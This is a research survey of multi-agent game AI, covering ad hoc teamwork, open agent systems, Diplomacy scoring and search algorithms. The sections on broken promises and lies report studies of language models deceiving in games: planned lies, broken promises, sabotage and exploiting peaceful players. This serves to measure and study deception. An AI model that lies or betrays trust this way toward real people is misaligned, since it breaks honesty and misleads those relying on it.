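Rahman and colleagues designed their method for ad hoc teamwork, in which a single agent must cooperate with teammates it has not trained with. In the open version, these teammates may also arrive and leave without notice. They tested the method in three games. In a foraging game, agents collect objects that may be too heavy for one agent alone. In Wolfpack, at least two hunters must surround their prey. In FortAttack, the learning agent joins a team of guards who defend a fort against attackers, and both sides can shoot.

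Teams had at most three members in training and up to five in the test. Two versions of the graph method took part:

| Average score with up to five per team | Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph method, two versions | 2.32 and 2.40 | 36.4 and 37.6 | 14.2 and 16.8 |
| Graph network that receives predictions of others' actions as an extra input | 1.80 | 30.9 | 8.1 |
| Graph network without predictions | 2.07 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
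| Padded network without predictions | 1.41 | 20.6 | −3.5 |

A network that accepts any number of players is not enough by itself, since in Wolfpack the plain graph network did worse than the padded one. How the agent uses its predictions about the others also matters. The scores don't measure how much any method lost by moving from three players to five, because each hunter's reward for a catch is twice the size of the pack, so larger teams can also earn more.

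Agents trained together as a team did badly with agents they hadn't trained with. The two methods that trained agents this way scored −6.0 and −4.8 in FortAttack. Self-play has the same weakness, because an agent learns conventions that only its training partners share.

In those games the agent could see everything. In *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues (2022) extended the method to games with hidden information and compared several ways of tracking what the agent can't see. One family of methods was best at remembering that an unseen teammate existed. Another was better at inferring the state of the game and what teammates were doing, and it earned more reward and handled new team sizes better. In a game with hidden territory, an agent may therefore benefit more from knowing what the other players are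 doing than from knowing who is still alive.

These games are very different from alliances among rivals. In foraging and Wolfpack, a random timer removes teammates, so the agent never has to learn whether it would be better off without one of them. In FortAttack, enemies can eliminate each other, but no one can change sides. An episode also ends as soon as the learning agent is shot, so the question of whether to reward an agent for what happens after its elimination doesn't arise. In all three games, each of the other agents follows one fixed policy for as long as it stays, so the learning agent gets no practice with an ally who cooperates for ten turns in order to attack on the eleventh.

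*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) studies teams in which one algorithm controls several members and strangers control the rest. A small game in the paper shows why copying a good individual agent isn't enough. Three players each pick 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them picks 1. Each stranger picks 1 with probability 1/3. If the algorithm controls one player, the team wins with probability 4/9 whatever that player picks. If it controls two players and gives them the same independent strategy, the team's best chance of winning is still 4/9. But if one always picks 0 and the other always picks 1, the team wins whenever the stranger picks 0, which happens with probability 2/3.

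Their algorithm, POAM, learns to summarise each agent's observations so as to predict what its teammates see and do. They tested it on a pursuit game and four battles from the video game StarCraft II. Each task had a fixed team size, and only the number of members POAM controlled varied between episodes. POAM ended ahead of the alternatives on three of the five tasks. It did worse on every task with teammates it had not met in training than with familiar ones, though still better than a version that didn't model its teammates.

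Players controlled by one algorithm also form an alliance in which betrayal is impossible. The gain from 4/9 to 2/3 requires one player to pick 0 every time, and that player loses nothing because the team shares the reward. If only the player who picked 1 were rewarded, the two would have to agree on whose turn it was to pick 1 and trust each other to keep to the agreement. POAM's training also uses the observations of every player, including the strangers, and a rival would be unlikely to share its observations.

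### Recent work on open systems

Researchers call a system open if its membership can change. Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025), in *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, trained two standard algorithms to fight fires on a small grid. In the open version, agents had to stop to refill or repair their equipment. Rewards fell, learning became less stable, and training took about 1.2 times as long. Saleh Abadi and Soh attribute this to misassigned credit. That may be partly right, but a team whose members keep stopping to refill would put out fewer fires even if it had learned perfectly.

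They padded the inputs but consider this a workaround, because it requires knowing the maximum number of agents. That requirement is much less of a problem in a game like Diplomacy, which never has more than seven players.

A critic that sees the whole state may also train agents to rely on information they won't have in play. In Diplomacy, it might penalise France for failing to foresee an attack that England and Germany had planned in private. To address this, TANDEM, the 2026 method whose model appeared above, computes one estimate from the full state and another from what the agent can observe. It trains the agent on the second and uses the first only when the two disagree about whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.

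In a firefighting task where agents left and returned, TANDEM scored 290 and the best of six older methods scored 285. In a harder version, TANDEM scored 307 and the best older method scored 315, a difference too small to be significant. Saleh Abadi and colleagues trained each method from only one random starting point, so these results are weak evidence about how well the methods handle changing teams.

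The firefighting tasks are fully cooperative, as are all the tasks used by Cohen and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. Saleh Abadi and Soh chose a fully cooperative task because it is hardest to tell who contributed what when agents share a reward. Rivals with separate payoffs avoid some of that difficulty, but they face problems a team never does, such as deciding whom to eliminate and whether to believe an offer of help.

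### Newcomers and jurors

Learning is easier when players can leave a game but not join it, because the maximum number of players is known from the start. The survivors have also watched each other play since the first turn, while a newcomer has no such record. *Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems* (2026) studies agents that repeatedly choose among options with unknown payoffs. It reports that newcomers with less accurate prior information add more uncertainty to everybody's learning. It also notes that earlier work in the field assumed that agents come from a fixed pool of limited size.

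Agents can also change while the group's membership stays the same. *PLATO* (2026) distinguishes the arrival and departure of agents from changes in their goals, preferences or abilities, and leaves those changes for future work. This is an unfortunate gap for games with alliances, because an ally can turn hostile without leaving the game.

Some players still affect the game after they are eliminated. In So Long Sucker, an eliminated player's chips may remain in play, but the player makes no more decisions, so the state only needs to include the chips. In Agent Island, eliminated players vote on the winner, so it would be wrong for a program to delete them. The model in *TANDEM* can handle this because it lets each player's available actions depend on the state. An eliminated player can stay in the active set with no available actions until the final vote.

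The juror's reward is harder to choose. If it is fixed when the juror is eliminated, the juror's vote can't affect it, so reinforcement learning won't train the juror to prefer one finalist to another. The finalists would then be unable to learn that betrayal loses votes, because the votes would follow no consistent pattern. For jurors to punish betrayal, the designer has to reward them for doing so or use players that already have preferences about whom to vote for, as language models may.

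## How skill, cooperation and betrayal are measured

The reward in training determines what an agent learns, and the score in testing determines which agent looks best. The simplest score is the share of games that an agent wins. In a seven-player game, equally skilled players would each win about 14% of the time. An agent that wins more often may be better than its opponents, but it may also have started in a good position or had neighbours who were busy fighting each other.

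### Designing a fair comparison

One solution is to change only the agent under test. Duffy and colleagues, for example, have each language model play full-press Diplomacy as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Differences between the models' results are then not due to the seat or the opponents. But the results apply only to France and to rather weak opponents, and some models play differently against strong ones. Kimi-K2, which came second in this test, was aggressive towards weak models and much more restrained with stronger ones.

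Chance still affects the results. Duffy and colleagues ran 20 games per model, and a player only as good as its opponents would win between zero and six games in 98% of such tests. Counting wins would therefore distinguish only models of very unequal skill. Twenty games cost between $15 for a small model and $250 for OpenAI's o3, so testing o3 for 20 games in each of the seven seats would cost about $1,750.

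A model's results can also depend on how many copies of it are playing. In the earlier game of left and right, the odd one out always gets nothing, so a researcher who tested only one left-picker against two right-pickers would wrongly conclude that picking right is the better strategy. Testing one agent among several copies of another, and then the reverse, can reveal this dependence.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models in groups of five, both with copies of themselves and with another model. In one of its games, the Diner's Dilemma, the players split a restaurant bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. A player always gains by ordering the expensive meal, but everyone is better off if all five order the cheap one. Before ordering, the players announce what they will choose, but they are free to order something else. When each model played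 only with copies of itself, Llama-4-Maverick did better, earning an average of 2.99 per round against 2.00 for GPT-5.2. But a lone Llama among four GPT players earned 0.82, while they earned 2.37 each. Llama earned only 0.23 when it announced after everyone else, apparently because it believed them.

In Cooperate to Compete, the four-player conquest game, players have different secret objectives, so some starting positions are easier than others. O'Neill and colleagues collected 82 positions from games between one human and three language models, then had only language models play from the same positions and compared the results position by position. The test counts only the positions where either the human or the model won and the other didn't, because matching results are no evidence that either plays better. The dice and the other players' choices still vary between games.

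To study a single decision, Duffy and colleagues also save an important position and replay it up to 120 times under different conditions. This takes about one eightieth as much computation as playing the same number of full games. In one experiment, every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had to win them over by a particular method, such as an apology or a lie. These replays measure the immediate effect of a message but not any later harm, such as Turkey losing allies when the other powers discover a lie.

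### Scoring a game

Many games of Diplomacy end without a winner, so researchers need a way to score the survivors. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) describes two scoring rules from a popular website for the game. Both give an outright winner all the points. In a draw, draw-size scoring gives every survivor an equal share, while sum-of-squares scoring, described earlier, gives more to those with more centres.

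In the earlier example, survivors with 16, 10 and 8 centres had sum-of-squares shares of 61%, 24% and 15%. If the leader takes one centre from the smallest power, the leader's share rises to 66%, and the share of the player with 10 centres falls to 23% even though it has lost no centres. That player therefore has a reason to defend the smallest power. Under draw-size scoring, the same player has a reason to help eliminate the smallest power, as long as the leader doesn't reach 18 centres, because two survivors would get 50% each instead of 33%.

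Duffy and colleagues use a third rule, the Game Score. It is the sum of the year a player survives to (the final year if it is never eliminated), the number of centres it has at that point and, for a winner, the number of years left before the limit. The table counts years from 1900, as the published scores imply, and uses a limit of 1925.

| Result for one player | Draw-size | Sum of squares | Game Score |
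|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminated in 1910 | 0% | 0% | 10 |
| Survives with 8 centres; the others have 16 and 10 | 33% | 15% | 25 + 8 = 33 |
| Wins in 1915 with 18 centres | 100% | 100% | 25 + 18 + 10 = 53 |
| Gamble: an even chance of that win or that elimination | 50% | 50% | 31.5 on average |

The Game Score rewards survival so heavily that the player with 8 centres should refuse the gamble in the last row, though it should accept under either of the other rules. A player who only held France's three original centres until 1925 would score 28. Among the 12 models with published scores, the lowest average was 29.4 and the highest, by o3, was 41.2.

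The scores correlate at 0.65 with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. This suggests that the Game Score reflects general ability, but it doesn't show how much of a model's success comes from negotiation. To investigate that, Duffy and colleagues ran the same test without messages. o3 led Kimi-K2 by 0.65 points with negotiation and by 3.1 without it. They suggest that o3's good relationships had made it reluctant to attack its allies. The evidence for this is weak, because only the lead without negotiation is statistically significant, and that doesn't establish that the two leads differ.

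Plackett-Luce ratings take the strength of the opponents into account. Each player *i* has a skill λᵢ, and its chance of winning is its share of all the skill at the table:

P(*i* wins) = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ.

Murphy uses this model for the seven-player game Agent Island, where the top-rated language model has a skill of 5.64. Against six rivals with a skill of 1, it should win 5.64/(5.64 + 6) of its games, or 48%. Against six rivals with a skill of 3, it should win 24%. Beating strong players therefore raises a rating more than beating weak ones. The rating has a 95% interval of 3.73 to 7.97, which gives the 48% prediction an interval of 38% to 57%. O'Neill and colleagues use a version of the same model to rate humans and language models on one scale.

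The formula assumes that the ratio between two players' chances stays the same whoever else is playing. This assumption can fail badly, as in the three-way duel, where White, the worst shot, survived 39.7% of the time and Black, who never misses, survived 22.2%. From those results, the formula would rate White 1.8 times as skilled as Black and predict that White wins 64% of their two-player duels. White wins only 33% of them, even when shooting first. Murphy acknowledges a related problem in Agent Island, where models tend to vote for finalists from their own provider.

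### Welfare Diplomacy

None of these scores measures how well all the players cooperate. Since standard Diplomacy is constant-sum, Mukobi and colleagues changed the payoffs to make cooperation among all players possible. In their variant, Welfare Diplomacy, players may keep fewer units than they have centres, and each winter they receive one welfare point for every centre beyond their number of units. The game lasts a fixed number of years and has no winner. Each player tries to collect as many points as it can.

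A player with five centres and two units receives three points that winter. If it disbanded both units, it would receive five, but it couldn't defend its centres. The seven players would do best as a group by dividing the map peacefully and disarming at once, but any one of them would then be tempted to rearm and conquer the rest.

Mukobi and colleagues prove that disarmament can be an equilibrium on a simplified map with at least six players. Each player takes one neutral centre, and all disband their units in an agreed year. If a player breaks the agreement, the others seize its centres. Disarming earlier earns everybody more points but leaves more time for someone to rearm, so the players must be able to organise a punishment. The plan fails if they disarm exactly two years before the end, because a player could then seize undefended centres before the others could respond.

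Mukobi and colleagues measure cooperation with Nash welfare, the product of all the players' average points per year. They report its seventh root, which puts it back on the scale of one player's points. For a given total, the product is lower when the points are shared less equally. If two players earn 10 points between them, the square root of the product is 5 when they earn 5 each, 3 when they earn 9 and 1, and 0 when one earns nothing. In the best possible result on the real map, everyone disarms in the first winter, with five centres each for six players and four for Italy. This gives a score of (5⁶ × 4)^(1/7), or about 4.84.

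An agent could score well on this measure by never attacking, even if it couldn't defend itself. Mukobi and colleagues therefore also measure exploitability, how much a player can gain by turning on the others. Their exploiter plays peacefully until three years have passed or the others have ten units or fewer between them. It then switches to a program trained by reinforcement learning to play no-press Diplomacy and conquers what it can. Once it has more than ten centres, or only two years remain, it disarms again and collects points.

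In these 2023 experiments, GPT-4 achieved the highest welfare when playing with copies of itself. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did better than players who moved at random, while many other models did no better or did worse. Welfare tended to rise when the models could exchange more messages. Players took far fewer centres from each other than in standard Diplomacy.

One exploiter was enough to take advantage of the peaceful agents. In one game, England had no units left and had just lost a home centre to Germany, yet in its private reasoning it praised Germany for upholding non-aggression pacts. The size of the exploiter's gain is uncertain because Mukobi and colleagues played one game in each of five seats and reported the largest gain, which tends to overstate the true figure. They also point out that the game has no experienced human players to compare with.

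### Broken promises and lies

Betrayal and deception are different things. A player can betray an ally by breaking an agreement that it made sincerely. It deceives an ally by trying to make it believe something false, whether or not they have an agreement. Two common measures, broken promises and contradictions between a player's private plan and its messages, can therefore give different answers:

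| What England does to France | Broken promise? | Plan contradicts message? | Betrayal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises peace while planning an attack, and attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Promises peace sincerely, then sees an opening and attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Promises peace while planning an attack, then calls it off | No | Yes | No |
| Promises support but writes an invalid order by mistake | Yes | No | No |
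| Says nothing and attacks | No | No | No |

To measure broken promises, O'Neill and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5.2, to list the agreements in each conversation, and a program to check them against the players' later moves. A player's follow-through rate is the share of its agreements that it keeps. This method also works for human players because it doesn't require knowing what they were thinking. However, the instructions to GPT-5.2 exclude vague assurances of help such as "I have your back", so a player could mislead others with these without lowering its follow-through rate. The rate also gives every agreement equal weight, so a player that keeps nine trivial promises and breaks the one that decides the game has a rate of 90%.

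Duffy and colleagues use one copy of GPT-4o to identify promises and another to judge whether the next set of orders keeps them. Failure to act counts as a broken promise. The four models they studied broke 66% to 76% of their promises of support but only 10% to 30% of their promises of neutrality. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand which promises would limit their freedom. A simpler explanation is that a player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but support requires a precise order, which the models often got wrong.

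The judges are only moderately reliable. In a check on 50 messages, they agreed 84% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.5. Kappa is the fraction of the possible agreement beyond chance that was achieved, (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *p* is the actual agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0.5 implies that *c* was about 68%, so much of the agreement was probably due to chance. All the judges were also versions of GPT-4o with different amounts of randomness, so they could make the same mistakes.

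*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts broken promises by whether the player and the group gain or lose, which a simple count would not show. Suppose a group needs one volunteer and two players have promised to volunteer. If one of them withdraws, it avoids the burden of volunteering and does no harm. If only one player has promised, its withdrawal hurts everybody, including itself. Some games offer no opportunity for a selfish lie, so Shi and colleagues divide the number of lies of each type by the number of situations where such a lie was possible. The calculation assumes that all other players keep their promises.

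Nine models broke their promises in 56.6% of situations on average, and most of the models usually did not mention this in their reasoning. But the researchers assigned the promises, and a model may not treat an assigned promise as its own.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues ask each model for a private plan, then a public announcement and finally an action. In the Diner's Dilemma, a player that announces the cheap meal but orders the expensive one has told a planned lie if its private plan was to order the expensive meal. If it had planned to order the cheap one, it changed its mind. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in this game, and it had planned more than 96% of those breaks. In a game about volunteering, it had planned only 4.5% of its breaks.

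Even a planned lie is not always a betrayal. The five Llama agents that earned 2.99 per round broke their announcements 98.4% of the time because they kept announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one, which benefited the whole table.

Private plans are also imperfect evidence, since a model's written plan may not reflect what determines its choice. The procedure may also influence the plans, because asking separately what a player will do and what it will say may suggest to the model that the two can differ. Models seldom mentioned breaking promises that researchers had assigned to them, but often planned to break their promises when asked to write a plan and an announcement separately.

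O'Neill and colleagues have GPT-5.2 read conversations together with the players' private reasoning and decide whether a player was deceptive. This can catch lies that break no agreement, such as those about a player's objective or its view of the board. When a prompt encouraged agents to deceive, the share of negotiations judged deceptive rose from 21% to 83%, while the follow-through rate fell only from 71% to 62%. The method can't be used to compare models with people, because the human players left no record of their private reasoning.

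Another approach is to have the players rate each other. In Duffy and colleagues' system, each power rates every other from −2 (enemy) to +2 (ally) after each round of negotiation. The ratings a power receives usually fall as it grows, even if it has kept its word, because a strong neighbour is dangerous. Duffy and colleagues therefore compare models with equally large armies. The ratings a power gives also may not match its actions. For example, it may move Turkey from "enemy" to "unfriendly" and keep attacking it.

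*Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses a reward model from Cicero, a program that plays full-press Diplomacy, to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive. A method based on what players stand to gain can detect a motive for betrayal, but a player with a motive may still be sincere.

Deception by silence is harder to measure than false statements. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026) surveyed 50 tests of deception in language models. All of them covered false statements, but only 18% covered the omission of relevant facts. In Shi's experiment, agents gathered resources and could say anything or nothing. Competing agents that planned to deceive almost always did so by withholding information. A measure that examines only messages would miss this. It would also miss a Diplomacy player who knows that an ally is about to be attacked and doesn't warn it.

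A model that rarely deceives may be unwilling to lie or bad at it. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by letting players choose their roles. Five players go on a mission, and each secretly decides whether to help or sabotage it. How often a model chooses sabotage measures its willingness to deceive, and how often it escapes detection helps measure its skill. All 12 models tested were willing to deceive.

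Olson and colleagues argue that models may lie in a game like Diplomacy because lying is part of the game. They therefore present the same rules as ten different stories, including one about allocating care in a hospital. But the rules still award points for successful sabotage, so a model may recognise the hospital story as a game too.

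## Choosing moves in Diplomacy without negotiation

No-press Diplomacy has no messages, so researchers have no promises or lies to count. Players can still help or turn on each other, but only through the orders they give their units. In 2019 the best program for this game only imitated human players. By 2022 another program had finished first in a tournament against human players. This progress was difficult because a player has too many possible combinations of orders to consider each one, and because a strategy that works with one set of opponents may fail with another.

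Unless noted otherwise, the scores below are sum-of-squares shares, so seven equally good players would average 14.3% each. In many of the tests, one agent plays against six copies of another.

### Copying human players

Programmers had been writing rules for Diplomacy programs since the 1980s, but people still played far better. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, instead trained a neural network on more than 150,000 games between people. Their program, DipNet, takes in the position and gives a probability for each order that a human player might write. One part of the network combines information from neighbouring provinces. Another part writes the orders one unit at a time, taking account of those it has already written. The probability of a complete set of orders is therefore a product:

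P(*o*₁, *o*₂, ..., *o*ₖ) = P(*o*₁) × P(*o*₂ | *o*₁) × ... × P(*o*ₖ | *o*₁, ..., *o*ₖ₋₁).

A player with 17 units and 26 possible orders for each has about 10^24 combinations of orders to choose from. DipNet chooses orders one unit at a time, so it computes only 17 × 26 = 442 probabilities to produce one combination. Because each order depends on the earlier ones, the network can also learn to support one army's attack with another army.

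DipNet beat popular rule-based programs, but it doesn't look ahead, and it copies people's mistakes along with their good moves. Paquette and colleagues tried to improve it through self-play, with little success. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) repeated the attempt with a better network and again found no significant gain.

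### Testing a sample of moves

Anthony and colleagues then found a kind of reinforcement learning that did work. They estimate that the seven players together have between 10^21 and 10^64 legal combinations of orders on a turn, so their method tests only a small sample:

1. Draw several complete sets of orders for the six opponents from a network that predicts their play.
2. Draw several candidate sets of orders for the player.
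3. Work out the position that would follow from each pairing of a candidate with a set of opponents' orders, and use a second network to estimate the player's final score from there.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest average.

Suppose France wants to move from Paris to Burgundy with support from Marseilles, and Germany is also trying to enter Burgundy. An Italian attack on Marseilles would cut the support, and then neither France nor Germany would get in. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that France's expected final score is 0.24 if it takes Burgundy, 0.14 if it fails, and 0.18 if it stays in Paris. If Italy attacks Marseilles in one of four sampled sets of orders, moving is worth (3 × 0.24 + 0.14)/4 = 0.215, so France should move. If Italy attacks in three of the four, moving is worth 0.165, so France should stay. The method tests every candidate move against the same sample,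 so that none looks better merely because it was tested against easier opposing orders.

The program plays many games against itself in this way. It then trains its networks to predict the orders it chose and the results of the games, and starts again with the improved networks. This procedure is called best response policy iteration.

A program that learns only to beat its latest version can end up cycling through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to rock is paper, the best reply to paper is scissors, and the best reply to scissors is rock again. Anthony and colleagues therefore also tried variants in which the program replies to a mixture of all its earlier versions. One variant picks a single earlier version at random and uses it to predict the moves of all six opponents, which preserves any coordination between them.

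The new agents clearly beat DipNet, though a specially trained opponent could still exploit them. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) report that the agents also did better than pure imitation, both when one of them played six imitation agents and when six of them played one, but were weaker than agents that search during play.

### Looking for an equilibrium on every turn

The first of those searching agents was SearchBot, which Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) describe in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*. They began with an improved imitator, called the blueprint, and trained it on 46,148 games from the website webDiplomacy, using only the orders of players with above-average ratings. The blueprint predicts what people will do and how the game will end.

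On each turn, SearchBot lists the most probable sets of orders for every player, usually five for each unit the player has. If all seven players had six units, each player would have 30 candidates. That still makes about 22 billion combinations, so SearchBot looks for an approximate equilibrium by regret matching, which needs to examine only a few combinations at a time.

An option's regret is the total amount by which it would have done better than the player's actual mix of options. In each round, the program draws one set of orders for every player and updates the regrets:

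new regret of *a* = old regret of *a* + value of *a* − average value of the current mix.

The player then chooses each option with a probability proportional to its regret and ignores options with negative regret. Suppose France starts with equal chances of two options, *A* and *B*. Against the first sample of opponents' orders, *A* is worth 0.30 and *B* 0.20, for an average of 0.25. Their regrets become +0.05 and −0.05, so France switches entirely to *A*. Against the second sample, *A* is worth 0.10 and *B* 0.30. France's current mix is now all *A* and earns 0.10, so *A*'s regret stays at 0.05 and *B*'s rises by 0.20 to 0.15. France next plays *A* a quarter of the time and *B* three quarters. The other six players adjust in the same way, and after 256 to 4,096 rounds SearchBot draws its orders from its latest mix. (The actual program also gives later rounds more weight.)

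To value a combination of orders, SearchBot simulates the next two or three movement turns with every player following the blueprint, then uses the network to estimate the final scores. The whole search takes between 2 and 20 minutes a turn.

With seven players, regret matching isn't guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium. Gray and colleagues checked that it came close to one when players were limited to the listed candidate orders, and that separate runs gave compatible answers. These checks cover only one turn and a few of the possible orders, so they don't show that SearchBot's strategy is an equilibrium of the whole game.

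Search more than doubled the score against six copies of DipNet, from 20.2% for the blueprint to 51.1% for SearchBot. SearchBot then played 116 anonymous games against people on webDiplomacy, winning 16 and drawing 43. Its average score, using each game's own scoring rule, was 26.6%, with a standard error of 3.2 points, and it ranked 17th of 901 players. Gray and colleagues kept improving the program during the three months of games, so these results combine several versions.

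The top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention also looked for weaknesses in the programs by playing repeatedly against six copies of one program at a time. Over 35 games against each program, the experts' average score was 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot. Against SearchBot, they scored only when they played France.

SearchBot was weakest near the end of a game. When one power is about to win, the others have to stop fighting each other and block it together, but SearchBot sometimes kept attacking the players whose help it needed. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion who reviewed some of its games, attributed one defeat as France largely to this. Gray and colleagues suggest that because players have more units late in the game, the short list of candidates may leave out the orders that would prevent defeat. They also suggest that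 the network's input, which includes only the position and the most recent orders, may not be enough to predict how a player will respond to being attacked.

### Learning without human games

SearchBot takes both its candidate moves and its expectations from people. In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues removed the human games altogether. Their agent, DORA, starts with random networks and learns only through self-play. On each turn, it finds an approximate equilibrium among candidate orders by regret matching, and then updates its estimate of how good the position is for each player:

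*V*(*s*) ← (1 − α) *V*(*s*) + α [*r* + γ Σ σ(*a*) *V*(*s*ₐ)].

Here *V*(*s*) is the estimated value of the position *s*, σ(*a*) is the equilibrium probability of the combination of orders *a*, and *s*ₐ is the position that results from those orders. *r* is the reward for the turn, γ discounts later rewards, and α sets how far each update moves the estimate. In practice, one network stores the estimates and a second learns to propose orders that have high probability in the equilibrium.

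An untrained network proposes poor orders, and DORA cannot learn a good move that the network never proposes. In one position, only two of Austria's possible sets of orders would dislodge a crucial French army, and a random choice would find one about once in a million tries. To find new candidates, DORA takes a promising set of orders, picks a place on the map, and randomly changes the orders of the player's own units next to it. It tries up to 1,000 such variants in training, adds the best to the candidates if it is a clear improvement, and computes the equilibrium again. This works much better than drawing complete sets at random because units close together usually need to coordinate.

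Bakhtin and colleagues first tested this on a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, which has the same map and enormous number of possible orders. Against top human players, DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. Self-play evidently worked despite the number of orders, at least when there was nobody to cooperate with.

In the seven-player game, results depended heavily on the other players. The third agent in the table uses the same kind of learning but starts from networks trained on human games and keeps its original proposals throughout the training games.

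| Score of one... | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | 3.2% and 7.5% (separately trained copies) | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

One SearchBot among six DORAs gets almost nothing, but one DORA among six SearchBots also gets less than an equal share. The middle entry helps explain how both can be true. Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA a second time from a different random start and placed each version among six copies of the other. The lone agent scored 3.2% in one case and 7.5% in the other. Two agents trained by the same method should be about equally skilled, so the likely reason for the low scores is that they had learned different conventions.

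For example, suppose France and England both want Germany out of Belgium, and each has one army next to it. The attack can work if either one attacks and the other supports, but if both attack they block each other, and if both give support neither army moves. As in the game of left and right, agents trained together can settle on either plan as their convention, and an outsider that has learned the other one will keep wasting its turns.

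This also makes one test of SearchBot harder to interpret. The two experts who scored 5.7% against six SearchBots may have done badly partly because the six copies were more compatible with each other than with the experts.

DORA was mediocre among human-like agents. Against six copies of DipNet it scored 22.8%, well above an equal share of about 14.3% but far below SearchBot's 49.4%. A different agent playing against six copies of DORA had almost no chance of doing well.

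### Staying close to human play

The agent in the table that began self-play from a human-like network still drifted away from human play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that it correctly predicted only 37.8% of human orders, and DORA only 29.1%. They also note that cooperation broke down when Paquette and colleagues trained DipNet by self-play.

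Their solution is human-regularised search, in which the program pays a penalty for straying from a model of how people play. Let τ(*a*) be the probability that a person would choose move *a*, as estimated by an imitator, and let *Q*(*a*) be the move's expected score. The program chooses its own probabilities π(*a*) to make

Σ π(*a*) *Q*(*a*) − λ Σ π(*a*) log [π(*a*)/τ(*a*)]

as large as possible. The first sum is the expected score. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the program's choices are from the human ones and is zero when they are identical. The number λ sets the price of being different. The solution has a simple form:

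π(*a*) is proportional to τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ).

Suppose people choose the first of two moves 80% of the time and the second 20%, but the first is worth 0.30 and the second 0.40. With λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.8 × *e*³ ≈ 16.1 and 0.2 × *e*⁴ ≈ 10.9, so the program plays the first move 60% of the time and the second 40%. After the penalty, this mix is worth 0.33. Copying people exactly would be worth 0.32, and always playing the second move would be worth only 0.24, because the penalty is larger when the program departs further from how people play.

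With λ = 0.02, the penalty for departing from the imitator's choices is smaller, and the program picks the second move with 97% probability. The two moves are equally likely when λ is about 0.07. As λ grows, the program's choices approach the imitator's, and as λ approaches zero, it chooses moves by score alone.

The values depend on what the other players do, so the program can't apply the rule just once. Jacob and colleagues' algorithm, piKL, works in rounds like regret matching. In each round it samples everybody's orders, updates the average value of each candidate and applies a version of the rule to every player. (Cicero, which negotiates with people, also uses piKL.)

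Jacob and colleagues tested several values of λ, which sets the penalty for unusual play. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders as accurately as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much as the imitator in games against six copies of the imitator. With a smaller penalty, λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than ordinary equilibrium search, which has no such penalty, and predicted human orders about 6% better.

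At λ = 0.001, an advantage of just 0.01 in value multiplies a move's odds over another by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, so human habits matter only when two moves are almost equally good, which is when players need a convention. The gain in strength is uncertain, however. In a mixed pool of eight agents, piKL averaged 32.9% and the same kind of search without the penalty averaged 31.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

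### Diplodocus

A program with a single λ has to use the same value for itself and everyone else, but it needs a high value to predict people and a low one to win. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues built an agent, Diplodocus, that uses separate values for these two purposes. In each round of its search, it draws a λ for each player at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, to represent uncertainty about how closely that player follows human habits. It uses 0.0001 for the final choice of its own orders. On the first turn it uses higher values, which make its openings more varied and more human.

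In the two-move example, a player with λ = 0.1 would choose the better move 40% of the time, and players with the three lower values would almost always choose it. Diplodocus would therefore predict that an opponent will choose it about 85% of the time, although the imitator predicts 20%. This makes sense if people are less likely than their imitator to make a serious mistake, as Bakhtin and colleagues believe. A program that plays the best reply to the imitator will rely on blunders that people don't make.

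Diplodocus trains much as DORA does. The main differences are that its networks are first trained on human games and that the new search replaces regret matching on every turn. The human model that sets the penalty stays fixed, so self-play can't gradually move the agent away from human conventions. During play, the search considers up to 30 sets of orders per player.

Two versions, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, differ in the values of λ used in training. Their average scores against a pool of other programs were 29% and 28%, compared with 20% for the best earlier agent. Most of the gain came from the training, since the new search brought little improvement when used with networks trained only to imitate people.

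Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one of four programs, and each program played 50 games. The people knew that one player was a program but not which one, so they couldn't gang up on it. The organisers paid them by the hour to remove any incentive to cheat by colluding. The ranks below cover the 39 people and four programs that played at least five games, and are adjusted for opponents and starting powers.

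| Player | Rank | Average score (± standard error) | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| Best-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| Person with the most games among the top eight | 5 | 22% ± 3 | 57 |
| BRBot, trained to reply to an imitator of people | 6 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
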